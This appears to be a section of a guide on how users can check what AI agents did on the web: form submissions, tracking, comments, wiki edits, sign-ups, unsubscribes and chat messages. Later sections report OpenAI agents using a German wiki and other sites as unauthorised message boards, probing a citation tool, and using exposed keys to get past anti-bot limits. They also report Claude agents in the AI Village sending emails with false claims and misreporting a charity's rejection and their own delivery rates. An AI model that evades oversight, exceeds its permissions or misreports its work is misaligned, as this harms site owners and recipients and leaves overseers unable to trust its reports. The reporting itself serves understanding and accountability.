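Companies the user has never heard of may have a copy of the request, though the user has none. *Are You Sure You Want to Contact Us?* (Starov, Gill and Nikiforakis, 2016) was the first large study of this. In January 2015, an automated browser visited the 100,000 most popular websites, found contact forms on about 17,000, and submitted about 82.5% of them. It submitted each form three times, using the same email address twice and a different one the third time. If the data sent to an outside company changed only on the third attempt, it probably contained the address, even if the address was encoded.

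They found that 6.1% of forms passed personal details to outside companies through tools the site had chosen to use. About half of these sites used form builders, which host a site's form and receive the messages first. If the clinic uses a form builder, that company may still hold the full request after the clinic's email has gone missing. Most of the other tools were for marketing. The researchers also received 309 emails from domains that their browser had never contacted.

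Another 2.5% of forms leaked details by accident because they put the contents of the fields in the web address, where advertising and analytics companies could read them. If the agent used the user's own browser, the message may still be in the browsing history, where the user can find it.

The study's software counted a submission as successful when the next page contained a phrase such as "thank you". The researchers therefore couldn't know how many messages the sites had actually accepted, which is the same problem the user had in the clinic case.

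A company can also receive what an agent types into a form when the agent never clicks "Send". *Leaky Forms*, a 2022 paper by Senol, Acar and colleagues, describes an automated browser that typed email addresses into forms on the top 100,000 sites and left without submitting anything. Tracking companies received the address, or a scrambled version of it, from 1,844 sites when the browser connected from the EU and 2,950 when it connected from the US. In the six weeks after the desktop crawls, 88 sites sent 290 emails to the addresses. A marketing email from the clinic would be weak evidence that it had received the appointment request, because typing the address might have been enough to trigger the email.

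Senol and colleagues wrote to 58 of the sites, and 30 replied. Several, including the project-management service Trello, said they hadn't known about the collection and removed it. The clinic's receptionist is even less likely than a site's owner to know which companies have a copy.

Both studies are dated, since browsers, privacy rules and tracking tools have changed. Later measurements suggest that the practice has continued, but they used different methods and samples, so they don't show whether it has grown. *Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025) examined 15,000 sites drawn from the top million. It found outside companies' scripts set up to detect keystrokes on 38.52% of the sites, and confirmed that at least 3.18% of the sites sent typed text to an outside server. The smaller figure is better evidence of copying, since a script can detect keystrokes without sending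 them anywhere.

For a clinic, the most relevant later study is probably *Tracker Installations Are Not Created Equal* (Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues, 2025), which examined how 40,150 sites, including 3,406 health sites, had set up trackers from Meta and Google. Meta's tracker was on 28.2% of the sites, and 62.3% of those installations were set to collect form data. Google's was on 72.6%, but only 11.6% of those installations were. Among health sites with Meta's tracker, 30.8% had it set to collect form data. These trackers look for contact details such as email addresses and phone numbers, so Meta might learn who had contacted the clinic without having the two sentences about the knee.

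Scripts that record typing can also capture the message. *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026) examined health lead-generation sites, which collect enquiries and pass them to companies looking for customers. Personal data from these sites went to 99 outside companies, and some of them received it keypress by keypress, even if the visitor abandoned the form. An agent looking for a clinic could mistake one of these sites for a clinic's own. The form would submit successfully, but the first call might come from a salesperson.

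## Comments and wiki edits posted without an account

A comment or wiki edit goes on a page anyone can open, so it should be easier to check than a message sent through a contact form. But if the text is missing, the user often can't tell why. The agent may also see text on its screen that nobody else can see.

Suppose a local-history blog gives the wrong opening year for a railway station, and Wikipedia's article on the town repeats the mistake. A user asks an agent to leave a comment on the blog and correct the article. The agent does both without logging in.

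### Comments that only the poster's browser displays

WordPress's default settings hold an agent's comment for moderation unless the site has already approved a comment under the same name and email address. Site owners can also choose to hold every comment.

While the comment awaits moderation, WordPress shows it to the browser that posted it. The agent sees its text under the article, next to the user's name and the date, usually with a small note saying it is pending. Some site designs leave out the note. A screenshot of a pending comment can therefore look almost the same as one of a published comment, and an agent that reports "I've posted the comment" may have missed the difference.

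This preview lasts longer if the agent ticks the checkbox for saving the commenter's name and email address in the browser. WordPress then sets cookies that last almost a year, and that browser keeps showing the pending comment. Otherwise, WordPress adds a code to the page's address, and the preview lasts ten minutes. During that time, anyone who opens that exact address also sees the comment, so a user who follows a link from the agent may wrongly conclude that the comment is public. A better test is to open the article's address without the code, in a browser that the agent didn't use.

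When a filter marks a comment as spam, WordPress normally doesn't display it even to its author. The comment may still be in the site's spam folder.

A missing comment is weak evidence that the agent failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents submit 100 comments to blogs that moderate comments. After a week, 50 are public, 25 are still in the queue, 10 are in spam folders, 5 have been moved to the trash by moderators, and 10 never reached the site. Users would be unable to find 50 of the comments, but the sites received 40 of those.

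WordPress can narrow this down because it rejects a comment, with a duplicate error, if the same author has already posted identical text in the same place. The check covers the moderation queue and the spam folder but not the trash. If the agent resubmitted all 50 missing comments, 35 would produce the error, confirming that the site still had the first copy, and the other 15 would be submitted as new comments. Retrying is much safer here than after clicking "Place order", but it works only if the agent saved the exact wording and uses the same name or email address. Some plugins change the check, and a moderator who deliberately deleted the first comment won't want it reposted.

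Even a published comment has limits as evidence. WordPress doesn't verify guests' names, so anyone could have posted under the user's name. The site's owner can edit the text, and WordPress keeps no public history of changes to comments. It stores the commenter's email address and IP address, but visitors can't see them.

### Finding the page again and keeping a copy

To find a post, the user also needs to know which site it is on. An agent told to "ask about this on a few railway forums" may choose sites the user has never visited. Search engines can take weeks to list a new comment, or may never list it. Posts on text-sharing sites are even harder to find, because many of these sites have no public index and a reader needs the exact address. An agent can prevent this by including the address of each post in its reply.

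The agent can also use the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to save a copy of the page. The archive fetches the page itself, without the agent's cookies, so its copy normally leaves out a pending comment. If the comment does appear, the user has dated, third-party evidence that it was public. This holds only if the agent submits the article's ordinary address, because the address with the preview code could make a pending comment look published. Some sites block the archive, and its copies can miss comments that load separately from the rest of the page.

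### What a wiki's revision history adds

Wikipedia saves a new version of an article with every edit. The history page lists each version with its time, the account that made it and usually a short explanation. If another editor reverses a correction to a station's opening year, the user can still open the version that contained it and see who reversed it.

In a dispute over a Wikipedia article that had become much shorter, a writer for The Signpost (2023), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write, compared the long version from September 2022 with one from late November 2023. A blog's comment section normally doesn't let readers look up earlier versions in this way.

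Wikipedia used to publicly list the network address of anyone who edited without logging in. Outsiders could match those addresses to organisations, and Willison's *List anonymous wikipedia edits from interesting organizations* links to a collection that included edits from CIA and Fox News addresses. Wikipedia now creates a temporary account for the editor instead, with a name such as "~2026-12345-67", and ties it to the browser with a cookie. The account lasts 90 days, and only certain trusted editors and staff can see the network address behind it.

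A temporary account has no password, so the user can't log in to it from another browser. But its list of contributions is public, and the user can open it from anywhere if the agent passes on the account name. This works even after a cloud browser has deleted its cookies, although the agent's next edit will then appear under a new name.

A user who doesn't know the name an edit was posted under can find it from the text that was added. Stanford University's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* describes a tool that identifies who added a given passage to a page, and another that lists all of an account's edits across Wikipedia and the other sites run by the Wikimedia Foundation.

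Wikis have moderation queues too. German-language Wikipedia normally shows readers the last reviewed version of an article, so a correction by a new or logged-out editor waits for approval. English-language Wikipedia does this on some articles. The edit appears in the public history while it waits, so the user can confirm that Wikipedia saved it. If the edit isn't there, it probably wasn't saved. Wikipedia blocks many network addresses that belong to hosting companies, so an agent in a cloud browser may be unable to save anything.

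Wiki administrators can delete a whole page, which removes its old versions from public view, or hide individual versions. Either action normally leaves a public log entry, but ordinary readers can no longer see the text.

### The German wiki case

In 2026, outside researchers used the public records of DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language programming wiki, to reconstruct many agent posts that its moderators had deleted. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents run by OpenAI had used it as a message board while working on timed web-lookup tasks, although OpenAI had not intended them to write to the web.

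Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August, without a tip-off, by searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They and two colleagues published their findings on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, with a publicly searchable copy of the data.

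News reports gave different totals. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) gave a range of 15,000 to 18,000 edits. *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) shows that the figures mostly count different things. The researchers found about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, including roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki, while Reuters reported "more than 15,000" edits.

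Reports of how long the activity lasted also varied, from about six weeks to three months. collusion.wiki published a timeline with more precise dates, which puts the first successful edit to DseWiki on 24 May. The agents edited on 26 of the next 30 days and stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from some activity on 1 and 2 July. The period from 24 May to 2 July is just under six weeks.

The moderators had deleted many of the pages before the researchers examined the wiki, but its edit history still contained most of the text. A few deleted pages could not be recovered. DseWiki saves every edit longer than 64 characters, and a related wiki saves those longer than 100. A user's correction of a single date could be shorter than either limit, so it might not be saved.

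### How the researchers linked the edits to OpenAI

DseWiki's logs were unusually open and even showed visitors' network addresses. The researchers used several kinds of evidence, none conclusive on its own.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Names such as "OpenAIResearcher", with about half of the accounts referring to OpenAI | The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's | Anyone can choose such a name |
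| 98.5% of suspected agent edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses | The agents ran on a cloud service that OpenAI uses | Azure has many other customers |
| Related traffic from ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's web-fetching service | OpenAI's software was opening pages on the wiki | Other programs can send the same name, and ordinary ChatGPT users can trigger the service |
| Visits from addresses associated with OpenAI, starting on 21 June | People at OpenAI had looked at the wiki | Reading a page doesn't show who wrote it |
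| An abrupt stop on 22 June | Someone may have shut the agents down | The tasks may simply have ended |

Together they make a strong case, because a hoaxer could have invented the names and rented computers from Azure but would have had trouble arranging visits from OpenAI's own addresses the day before the posts stopped. The researchers acknowledged that they could read what the agents wrote on the wiki but not the agents' internal reasoning, which OpenAI held, and that they didn't know whether the tasks were part of training or testing.

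OpenAI at first declined to discuss a report it hadn't reviewed and disputed that the activity amounted to hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. On 5 September, it confirmed the main point, saying that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

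It is less clear when OpenAI knew. The company didn't say in its statement, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied only that its lawyers had pressured anyone. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but wouldn't say when.

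Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, accuses OpenAI of a cover-up. He points out that OpenAI did not mention the wiki in its 26 August technical report on a later attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face, or in its 31 August reply to members of Congress. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and the wiki activity as misalignment, meaning that the agents had failed to follow human intentions. It also argued that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet.

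The visits from OpenAI's IP addresses are good evidence that someone there saw the wiki in June, but they don't show who understood what it was or which executives heard about it. That information would be in the company's internal records, if anywhere.

Attribution was much harder on sites with fewer posts. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes volunteers who searched for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases, and reported likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most finds were a handful of posts, and many had no independent confirmation. The volunteers could read the messages but mostly couldn't tell who had run the agents. One site was a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, where Fortune (2026) reported close to 30 edits. At the time of the Axios article, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. In a Reuters report carried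 by Euronext, the company said a wider review was under way and had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

### The Wikimedia Foundation's investigation

These reports led the Wikimedia Foundation to search its own sites. It published its findings on 5 October 2026 in a statement by Selena Deckelmann, which Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes at length.

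Almost all of the edits the foundation identified were tests in "sandbox" areas, pages where people can practise editing. A few others changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation believed these were "potentially malicious" attempts to make the tool fetch data from other websites. None of the edits were on pages that general readers normally see, and nobody had sought the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots.

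Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes the edits as "not published", which could mislead readers because a sandbox edit is still saved and has an entry in the public history. The foundation also released a list of the edits, so outsiders can look them up as long as the pages remain visible.

The foundation wrote that it "believe[s]" OpenAI operated the agents behind the edits. It said other agents, which had left notes about their tasks on a public notepad it hosts, were "likely" OpenAI's too, but that the activity was difficult to investigate and attribute. It found no evidence that agents had coordinated through its sites or compromised its systems. OpenAI didn't respond to Greig's request for comment.

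This caution matters because the foundation can see more than an outside researcher can, including the network addresses behind recent edits. But it normally keeps such data for no more than 90 days, so an investigator who starts later may have little beyond the public history.

### One correction instead of 17,000 edits

An ordinary user already knows which agent was supposed to post, and wants to find one correction and check that it went through. The researchers, by contrast, had thousands of posts and wanted to know who was responsible for them.

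Most of the evidence that identified OpenAI would not identify a user. With a cloud browser, the site's log records the provider's network address rather than the customer's. A single comment also lacks repeated names and phrases to search for.

The user needs to match the agent's own record to the public page. If the agent saved the exact text, the time and the page's address, and the page's history shows an edit with the same text at that minute, there is little doubt that the agent made it. For a wiki edit, the best thing to save is the permanent link to that version, which usually still works after someone changes the article. For a comment, the nearest equivalent is an archived copy.

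OpenAI could also consult its own records of what its agents had done, which the researchers couldn't. An ordinary user usually sees only part of the agent's record of its actions, but can check it against a public post, which is independent evidence.

Public records can also preserve information the user would rather remove. If the agent pastes the user's phone number into an article, editing it out leaves the number in the older version until an administrator hides it. The researchers had to remove personal information from the DseWiki data before releasing it. Fortune reported that agents had exposed one person's access key on a university's public statistics page through their page requests, without posting anything.

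### TomWikiAssist and the value of a named account

The Wikipedia edits of an agent called Tom are much easier to trace because it used a permanent account. CyberPings' *Wikipedia AI Agent Ban Sparks Concerns Over Bot Behavior*, an AI-assisted news summary, names the account as TomWikiAssist and the agent's creator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. The agent worked on articles including "Long Bets" and "Scalable Oversight" before Wikipedia's editors banned it, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

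Anyone who knew the account name could open its contribution history and see which pages it had edited and when, without having to infer from network addresses or writing style that the edits belonged together. A ban stops an account from editing but doesn't erase its history, so Jacobs could still check the agent's work without its help. For a user who wants a record, this single history is the main advantage of a permanent account over a series of temporary ones.

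Wikipedia's editors couldn't tell from the account name who was behind the agent. They tried to find out, and Jacobs objected, according to Gizmodo.

The contribution history also didn't show how much the agent had decided for itself. Such a history shows what an account added and when, but the instructions behind an edit are in the conversation between the agent and its operator. In a blog post about the ban, the agent wrote that it had chosen its article topics. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience.

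## Sign-ups, unsubscribes and other requests made without logging in

Some web requests change a site's database without changing anything the user can see. Suppose a user asks an agent to sign them up for the council's flood alerts and take them off a furniture shop's mailing list. Neither task needs a login, and the agent reports that it has done both. If the unsubscribe request failed, the user will find out when the shop next emails them, but if the sign-up failed, they may not find out until there is a flood and no alert arrives.

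### Requests that should only read

By convention, opening a link shouldn't change anything on a site. The HTTP standard, RFC 9110, defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning the browser neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET, the method a browser uses to open a link, is safe. So are HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE, which programs use mostly for checks and diagnostics. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) added another safe method, QUERY, which lets a program send a payload without asking for a change. POST, PUT and DELETE are unsafe.

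A safe request can still have side effects. The server may write a log entry or charge an advertiser for a click. Under the standard, the person who opened the link isn't accountable for these effects because they didn't ask for them.

HTTP doesn't enforce the convention that opening a link should only retrieve a page. A programmer can write a site that deletes a record whenever someone opens an address ending in "?do=delete". The standard requires site owners to prevent this, but many sites still have links that trigger an action when opened. Emails often contain them, with labels such as "Unsubscribe", "Confirm your address" or "Yes, I'll attend". An agent asked to read an invitation could accept it by opening the wrong link, then report only that it had read the page.

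A harness could ask for the user's approval before every unsafe request, but it would miss these links because the browser opens them with GET.

### The Web Accelerator deletions of 2005

In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing partly by prefetching, or loading the pages behind links before anyone clicked them. The same week, the software company 37signals launched Backpack, an online personal organiser. *Google Web Accelerator* (Jason, 2005), a post on the company's blog, describes users reporting that their Backpack pages were "disappearing". The staff were puzzled until they found that the accelerator was opening every link on a page, including the "delete" links. A JavaScript "Are you sure?" prompt on such a link could not prevent the deletion, because it ran only when someone clicked, and the accelerator requested the address directly.

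Hicks (2005) reports in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that 37signals blocked Google's accelerator within 30 minutes of working out the cause. Google's Marissa Mayer said the program skipped links with a question mark in the address, because links that perform a function usually have one, but she conceded that this assumption might be wrong. Another user told Hicks that he couldn't stay signed in to his webmail, apparently because the accelerator kept opening the sign-out link.

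Having accounts didn't help the affected Backpack users understand what had happened. The requests came from their own browsers while they were logged in, so in an ordinary server log it would have looked as if they had deleted the pages themselves. The accelerator labeled its requests as prefetches, and Jason advised other developers to block requests with that label, but common log formats don't include it.

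Developers disagreed about who was at fault. 37signals' president, Jason Fried, acknowledged to Hicks that deletions should technically use buttons rather than links. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that the HTTP standard of the time stated only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do more than retrieve information, a phrase that allows exceptions in internet standards. The current standard uses "MUST" in requiring site owners to block unsafe actions requested through safe methods such as GET.

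ImperialViolet (2005), a blog by a Google employee, describes an early wiki that had a "Delete this page" link at the bottom of each page. Google's search crawler followed the links and deleted the whole site. Google learned of it only when the owner emailed to ask for the website back. The blogger believed that staff had recovered it from the crawler's data.

### What a server log holds

Most web servers write one line to a log for each request. For the flood-alert sign-up, it might look like this invented example:

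```
203.0.113.7 - - [14/Nov/2026:10:32:07 +0000] "POST /alerts/subscribe HTTP/1.1" 200 1874 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) Chrome/142.0"
```

The server's log line contains the IP address that sent the request, the time, the method and path, the status code, the size of the response and the browser's name. It doesn't contain the user's email address, because servers don't normally log the body of a request. If the form had used GET, the email address would have been in the URL, which the server logs.

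No general rule sets how long sites keep these log entries. The HTTP standard recommends removing personal information from logs once the site no longer needs it for security, auditing or fraud control. Small sites often leave their software's default setting in place. On Debian and Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux, the Apache web server starts a new log file each day and keeps 14 old ones, which cover about two weeks of requests. Larger organisations often keep logs for a few months.

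Even while the log line exists, the user can rarely find it or show that it is theirs. Logs are normally private, so someone at the council would have to search for it. The user could give the exact time, but several lines might match on a busy site, and other customers may share a cloud browser's network address. This also hinders a legal request for the data, which a later section covers.

A log line is much easier to find if the web address contains something distinctive. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) describes an accidental example at Vanderbilt University. Kenneth DeGraff, one of the outside researchers looking for more activity by the agents that had posted on the German wiki, linked some of it to the university's public statistics page. The page showed that agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands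 of times. Anyone could see the requests there, including the agents' queries for FBI crime data and one person's access key.

DeGraff found that the agents had searched the web for keys people had left exposed, then used them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The data was meant for the public, and the researchers said the agents had bypassed the site's anti-bot restrictions rather than hacked a private database. A key's owner would have had no reason to look for it on a university's traffic page. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had engaged with US government websites (Associated Press, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure*, 2026).

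An agent could make a request easier to find later by adding a random code to the page's address, such as "?ref=7f3k9". Most sites would ignore the code but log it, and the site's staff could then search for it. The log entry would show that the agent had opened the page, but probably not that the site had accepted the form.

### Confirmed sign-up

Some mailing lists add an address as soon as someone submits it. Others use confirmed sign-up (double opt-in), in which the site stores the address as pending and emails it a link containing a random code. The subscription starts only when someone opens the link and, on some sites, clicks a button on the linked page.

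When an agent signs a user up for a council's alerts and the site emails a confirmation request, that email gives the user a dated record that names the list. It also shows that the site accepted the form and that the agent typed the address correctly. But the user isn't subscribed until the request is confirmed. An agent that sees "Thanks for signing up! Please check your inbox" may report that the alerts are already on, and unless it can open the user's email, the user has to confirm the subscription.

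If no email arrives, the address may have been mistyped or a spam filter may have caught the message, as with a guest order, but the user may also be on the list already. Some sites show existing subscribers the usual page and send nothing, so that strangers can't use the form to find out who subscribes.

A confirmation email also limits the damage from a typo in the address, because the stranger who receives it can ignore it. Without that step, the stranger would get flood alerts for someone else's street, and the user would get none.

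The site's own record is usually better too. EU data protection law requires a company that relies on consent to be able to show that the person gave it, so many senders store the times of the sign-up and the click on the confirmation link. The recorded click may not be the user's, though, because anti-spam software sometimes opens the links in incoming mail to check them. If opening the link is enough to confirm a subscription, the software can confirm one that the user never noticed.

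### One-click unsubscribe

The same software causes accidental unsubscribes. Bulk emails often include an unsubscribe address in their headers, the technical fields that readers don't normally see. Levine and Herkula (2017) explain in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (RFC 8058) that senders can't tell whether a person or a scanner opened such an address. Senders therefore had it lead to a page with a confirmation button, assuming that only a person would click it. A computer-use agent, however, often will. The confirmation page also breaks the unsubscribe buttons built into mail programs, as CSA's *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header* (2017) points out.

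RFC 8058 solves this by using POST requests, which scanners don't normally send. The sender adds a second header showing that it supports one-click unsubscribing, and signs both headers cryptographically. When the user clicks the mail program's "Unsubscribe" button, the program sends a POST request to the address in the first header, with the fixed payload "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click". The sender's server can then remove the user from the list without any further input.

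A one-click unsubscribe request must not include cookies or login details, so the web address has to identify both the recipient and the list. It should also contain a code that is hard to forge. Levine (2017) noted in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers*, a message to developers of mailing-list software, that senders therefore have to send each subscriber a separate copy of the email. The design spread further after Gmail and Yahoo announced in October 2023 that bulk senders would have to support it, according to Mailgun's *What is RFC 8058*.

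One-click unsubscribing leaves the user much less evidence than confirmed sign-up does. RFC 8058 doesn't require the sender to email a confirmation or show a page. The mail program may display "Unsubscribed", but it bases that message on, at most, the status code the sender's server returned. If an agent clicks the button and takes a screenshot, the screenshot therefore contains no statement from the sender.

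An old newsletter is the best thing for a user to keep, because its headers contain the code that identifies the subscription. The shop's log may identify the sender only by the mail company's network address, but the code appears in the request's path, so staff can match the request to the user for as long as they keep the log. Levine and Herkula acknowledge that anyone with access to the message can unsubscribe its recipient, so a user who forwards a newsletter to a friend may also be letting the friend cancel the subscription.

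If the connection drops, the agent can simply try again, because unsubscribing is idempotent, unlike ordering a drain pump.

### Watching whether the mail stops

The main way to tell whether an unsubscribe request worked is to see whether the emails stop. US law gives commercial senders 10 business days to comply, so an email that arrives in the first two weeks doesn't mean the request failed.

With invented numbers, suppose that 80% of unsubscribe attempts work and that the furniture shop sends its newsletter in 90% of weeks. Suppose also that a successful attempt always stops the newsletter. If none comes in the first week after the deadline, the chance that the attempt worked is:

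0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.8 / 0.82 ≈ 98%

If the shop emails only one week in four, a week without email raises the chance that the unsubscribe worked from 80% to 84%, so the user has to wait longer for stronger evidence. Silence after an unsubscribe request suggests success, unlike silence after a guest order, which suggested that something had gone wrong.

If the shop's emails stop appearing in the inbox, the user should check the spam folder before concluding that the unsubscribe worked. Levine and Herkula note that some mail programs combine unsubscribing with reporting junk, so the emails may still be arriving there. If the same newsletter arrives after the deadline, that is strong evidence that the unsubscribe failed. If a different email arrives, the user may be on a second list, or the message may be a delivery notice, which an unsubscribe doesn't normally stop.

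Waiting for an alert is a poor way to check the flood-alert sign-up, because the council might send only two a year. A confirmation or welcome email is much better evidence. If there isn't one, the user can submit the form again and look for a message that the address is already on the list. Some mail services also let users add a tag to their address, such as "+flood" before the @ sign. If the agent signed up with a tagged address, the tag on any later mail shows which form the address was entered in.

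### Polls, petitions, abuse reports and cookie choices

A user has almost no way to check whether an agent's vote in an online poll counted. The total may rise from 4,212 to 4,213 after the agent votes, but someone else could have cast that vote. Many polls block repeat votes by cookie or network address, so a site may reject a vote from an agent in a cloud browser because another customer's agent has already voted from the same address. If the site shows the results either way, the agent may not notice the rejection.

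Petitions are often easier to check because many confirm signatures by email. The UK Parliament's petitions site, for example, counts a signature only after the signer opens a link in an email, so an agent that only fills in the form hasn't signed the petition.

Whether an abuse report leaves a record often depends on whether the agent gave contact details. Under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content must confirm receipt of a report of illegal content if the report includes an electronic contact address, and must later tell the sender what it decided. A user whose agent reported a post anonymously can only check whether the post is still up, and its absence wouldn't confirm that the report was made, because the author may have deleted it.

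An agent may click "Accept all" on a cookie banner just to clear it from the screen, and not tell the user. The site usually stores the choice in the browser. If the agent used the user's own browser, the choice may last for months, but the user can often see and change it in the site's cookie settings. If the agent used a cloud browser, the choice lasts only as long as that browser's cookies. The site may also keep a log of consents, but it normally files each one under a random identifier from the cookie, so once the cookie is gone, the user can't identify their own record.

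## Messages sent through chat windows, marketplaces and other people's accounts

Suppose a user wants a second-hand bicycle. An agent asks a bike shop's support chat about frame sizes, messages a seller on a classifieds site, and uses the advert's "Email this to a friend" button to ask the user's sister for her opinion. It also uses its own mailbox to email a charity that repairs old bikes. Whether the user can reread any of these messages depends mostly on whose account sent them.

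| Channel | Who holds the text | Does the user get a copy? | When the user's access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window on a company's site | The company and its chat-software supplier | Sometimes, by email or in the same browser | When the cookie expires or someone clears it, unless there is an emailed copy |
| "Contact the seller" form | The seller and sometimes the marketplace | Only if the marketplace keeps a thread or emails a copy | When the marketplace removes the thread |
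| "Email this to a friend" | The friend and perhaps the site | Rarely | There is usually nothing to lose |
| Mailbox of the agent's operator | The operator and the recipient | Only if the operator shares it or the agent copies the user in | When the operator closes the mailbox or withdraws access |

### Chat windows on company sites

Many companies rent their chat window from a software supplier, and the visitor's view of past chats usually depends on a cookie. Intercom's *Product Privacy Notice* (2025) lists a cookie that links a browser to its conversations for nine months after a visit. Crisp's *Web Chat SDK* gives a default of six months, which the site can shorten. With ServiceNow's software, a guest who refreshes the page starts a new conversation and loses the old one, unless an administrator has changed the setting. An agent that reloads a frozen chat page could therefore lose the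 only transcript the user might have seen.

Zoho's *Let your visitors hold down all the conversations* warns that a site may not recognise a visitor who returns in a different browser, so a chat held in a cloud browser probably won't appear on the user's own laptop.

An emailed copy is much better, but the company decides whether to offer one. Slack promises to email a copy when a support chat ends. According to Comm100's *How to Set Up Transcript Emails to Visitors*, visitors can send themselves a transcript if the company has enabled the feature. By default, Zendesk adds the transcript to the support ticket as a public reply, which the customer receives in email notifications. A company can instead file it as an internal note that only its staff can see, and the agent probably can't tell which setting applies.

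In *Do users always receive an email transcript of the Intercom conversation?*, a 2022 forum thread, one customer described testing what visitors receive. Intercom emailed a reply if the visitor had left an address and hadn't seen the reply after about two minutes, but there was no button for a full transcript. If Intercom still works that way, an agent that reads every reply promptly leaves the user with no email.

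When two people share a browser, the record of a chat can go to the wrong person. Zendesk says that if a second person starts a chat in the same browser under a new name and email address, its system still attributes the ticket to the first person. An agent working for a couple in one browser could therefore mix up their enquiries. Signing in avoids most of these problems, because Zendesk syncs a signed-in customer's conversations across devices.

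### Contacting a seller through a masked address

Marketplaces often hide buyers' and sellers' email addresses from each other. Elastic Email, which sells email-sending services, gives the example of an imaginary bike site. The seller receives the buyer's message from a masked address at the site's domain. When the seller replies, the site forwards the reply to the buyer's real address and masks the seller's.

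If the agent writes from the user's own email account, the user has a copy in the sent folder. This can happen on craigslist, where the "Reply" button can open a mail program and the site relays the message to the poster, according to craigslist's *replying to posts*. If the agent types into a form on the marketplace's page, the marketplace sends the email and the user's sent folder has no copy. Some marketplaces keep a thread that both sides can open. Airbnb does and craigslist doesn't, according to Elastic Email's guide, but the guide is undated and comes from neither company.

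A relay also makes delivery problems harder to see. *Set up anonymized email relay addresses*, a guide from the messaging company Customer.io, warns businesses that the company can give them less help with delivery if they use relay addresses, because it can't see the recipients' real domains. A buyer can see even less, because if the seller's mailbox is full, the failure notice may go only to the marketplace. Some failure notices do reach the sender. Craigslist advises people who receive a "message undeliverable" error to check first that the advert is still live.

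### Emailing a page to a friend

When someone uses an "Email this to a friend" form, the site's server sends the email, usually from the site's own address. The user gets no copy unless the form offers one, and any failure notice normally goes to the site. The site may log that it sent an email, but it has little reason to keep the text.

The user can ask the sister whether she got the email. If she hasn't seen it, it may be in her spam folder, or the agent may have sent it to a stranger. To find out which, the user needs the address the agent typed.

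### Mailboxes that belong to the operator

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it. If the operator gives the agent a mailbox, sent messages, replies and failure notices collect there. The user can read them only with the operator's help, unless the agent copies the user on each email. The same applies if an agent writes from a colleague's account, since the colleague has the sent folder and receives the replies.

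The operator and the agent may both leave the inbox unread. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that the project's agents often don't read incoming emails. Willison (2025) points out in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* that an agent with an unrestricted browser could also register a free webmail account that its operator doesn't know about.

### The AI Village's 300 emails

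The AI Village is a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. Models from several companies each get a computer, internet access and a Google Workspace account with Gmail, and they work on shared goals in a group chat. In October 2025, the goal was to reduce global poverty. The agents built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and emailed charities to promote it. In November, they built a daily puzzle game and promoted that too.

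Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. Most of the emails contained false statements.

The figure of 300 is approximate, and Tekofsky doesn't explain how the project counted. Willison quotes an earlier version of the post in which the agents "sent" about 300 emails, but the current version reads "attempted to send". Two summaries on the project's website give lower figures, which add up to roughly 200. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) puts the charity campaign at more than 60 to 70 emails, and AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* puts the game campaign at 120 to 150. A language model wrote both summaries, and both carry a warning that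 they may be inaccurate, so Tekofsky's figure is probably better.

The agents' own delivery figures were much higher. According to the game summary, they recorded all 60 emails to healthcare organisations as delivered because none had bounced, and found 6 bounces among 29 emails to technology and gaming contacts. That would make 83 deliveries from these two batches alone, which is hard to reconcile with a few dozen people reached in both campaigns. Both could be true if many of the emails went to mailboxes that nobody reads.

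The agents also misreported the answers they got. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied personally, and it turned them down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. In later emails, agents claimed that Heifer was deploying it around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 did so even though its notes recorded the rejection.

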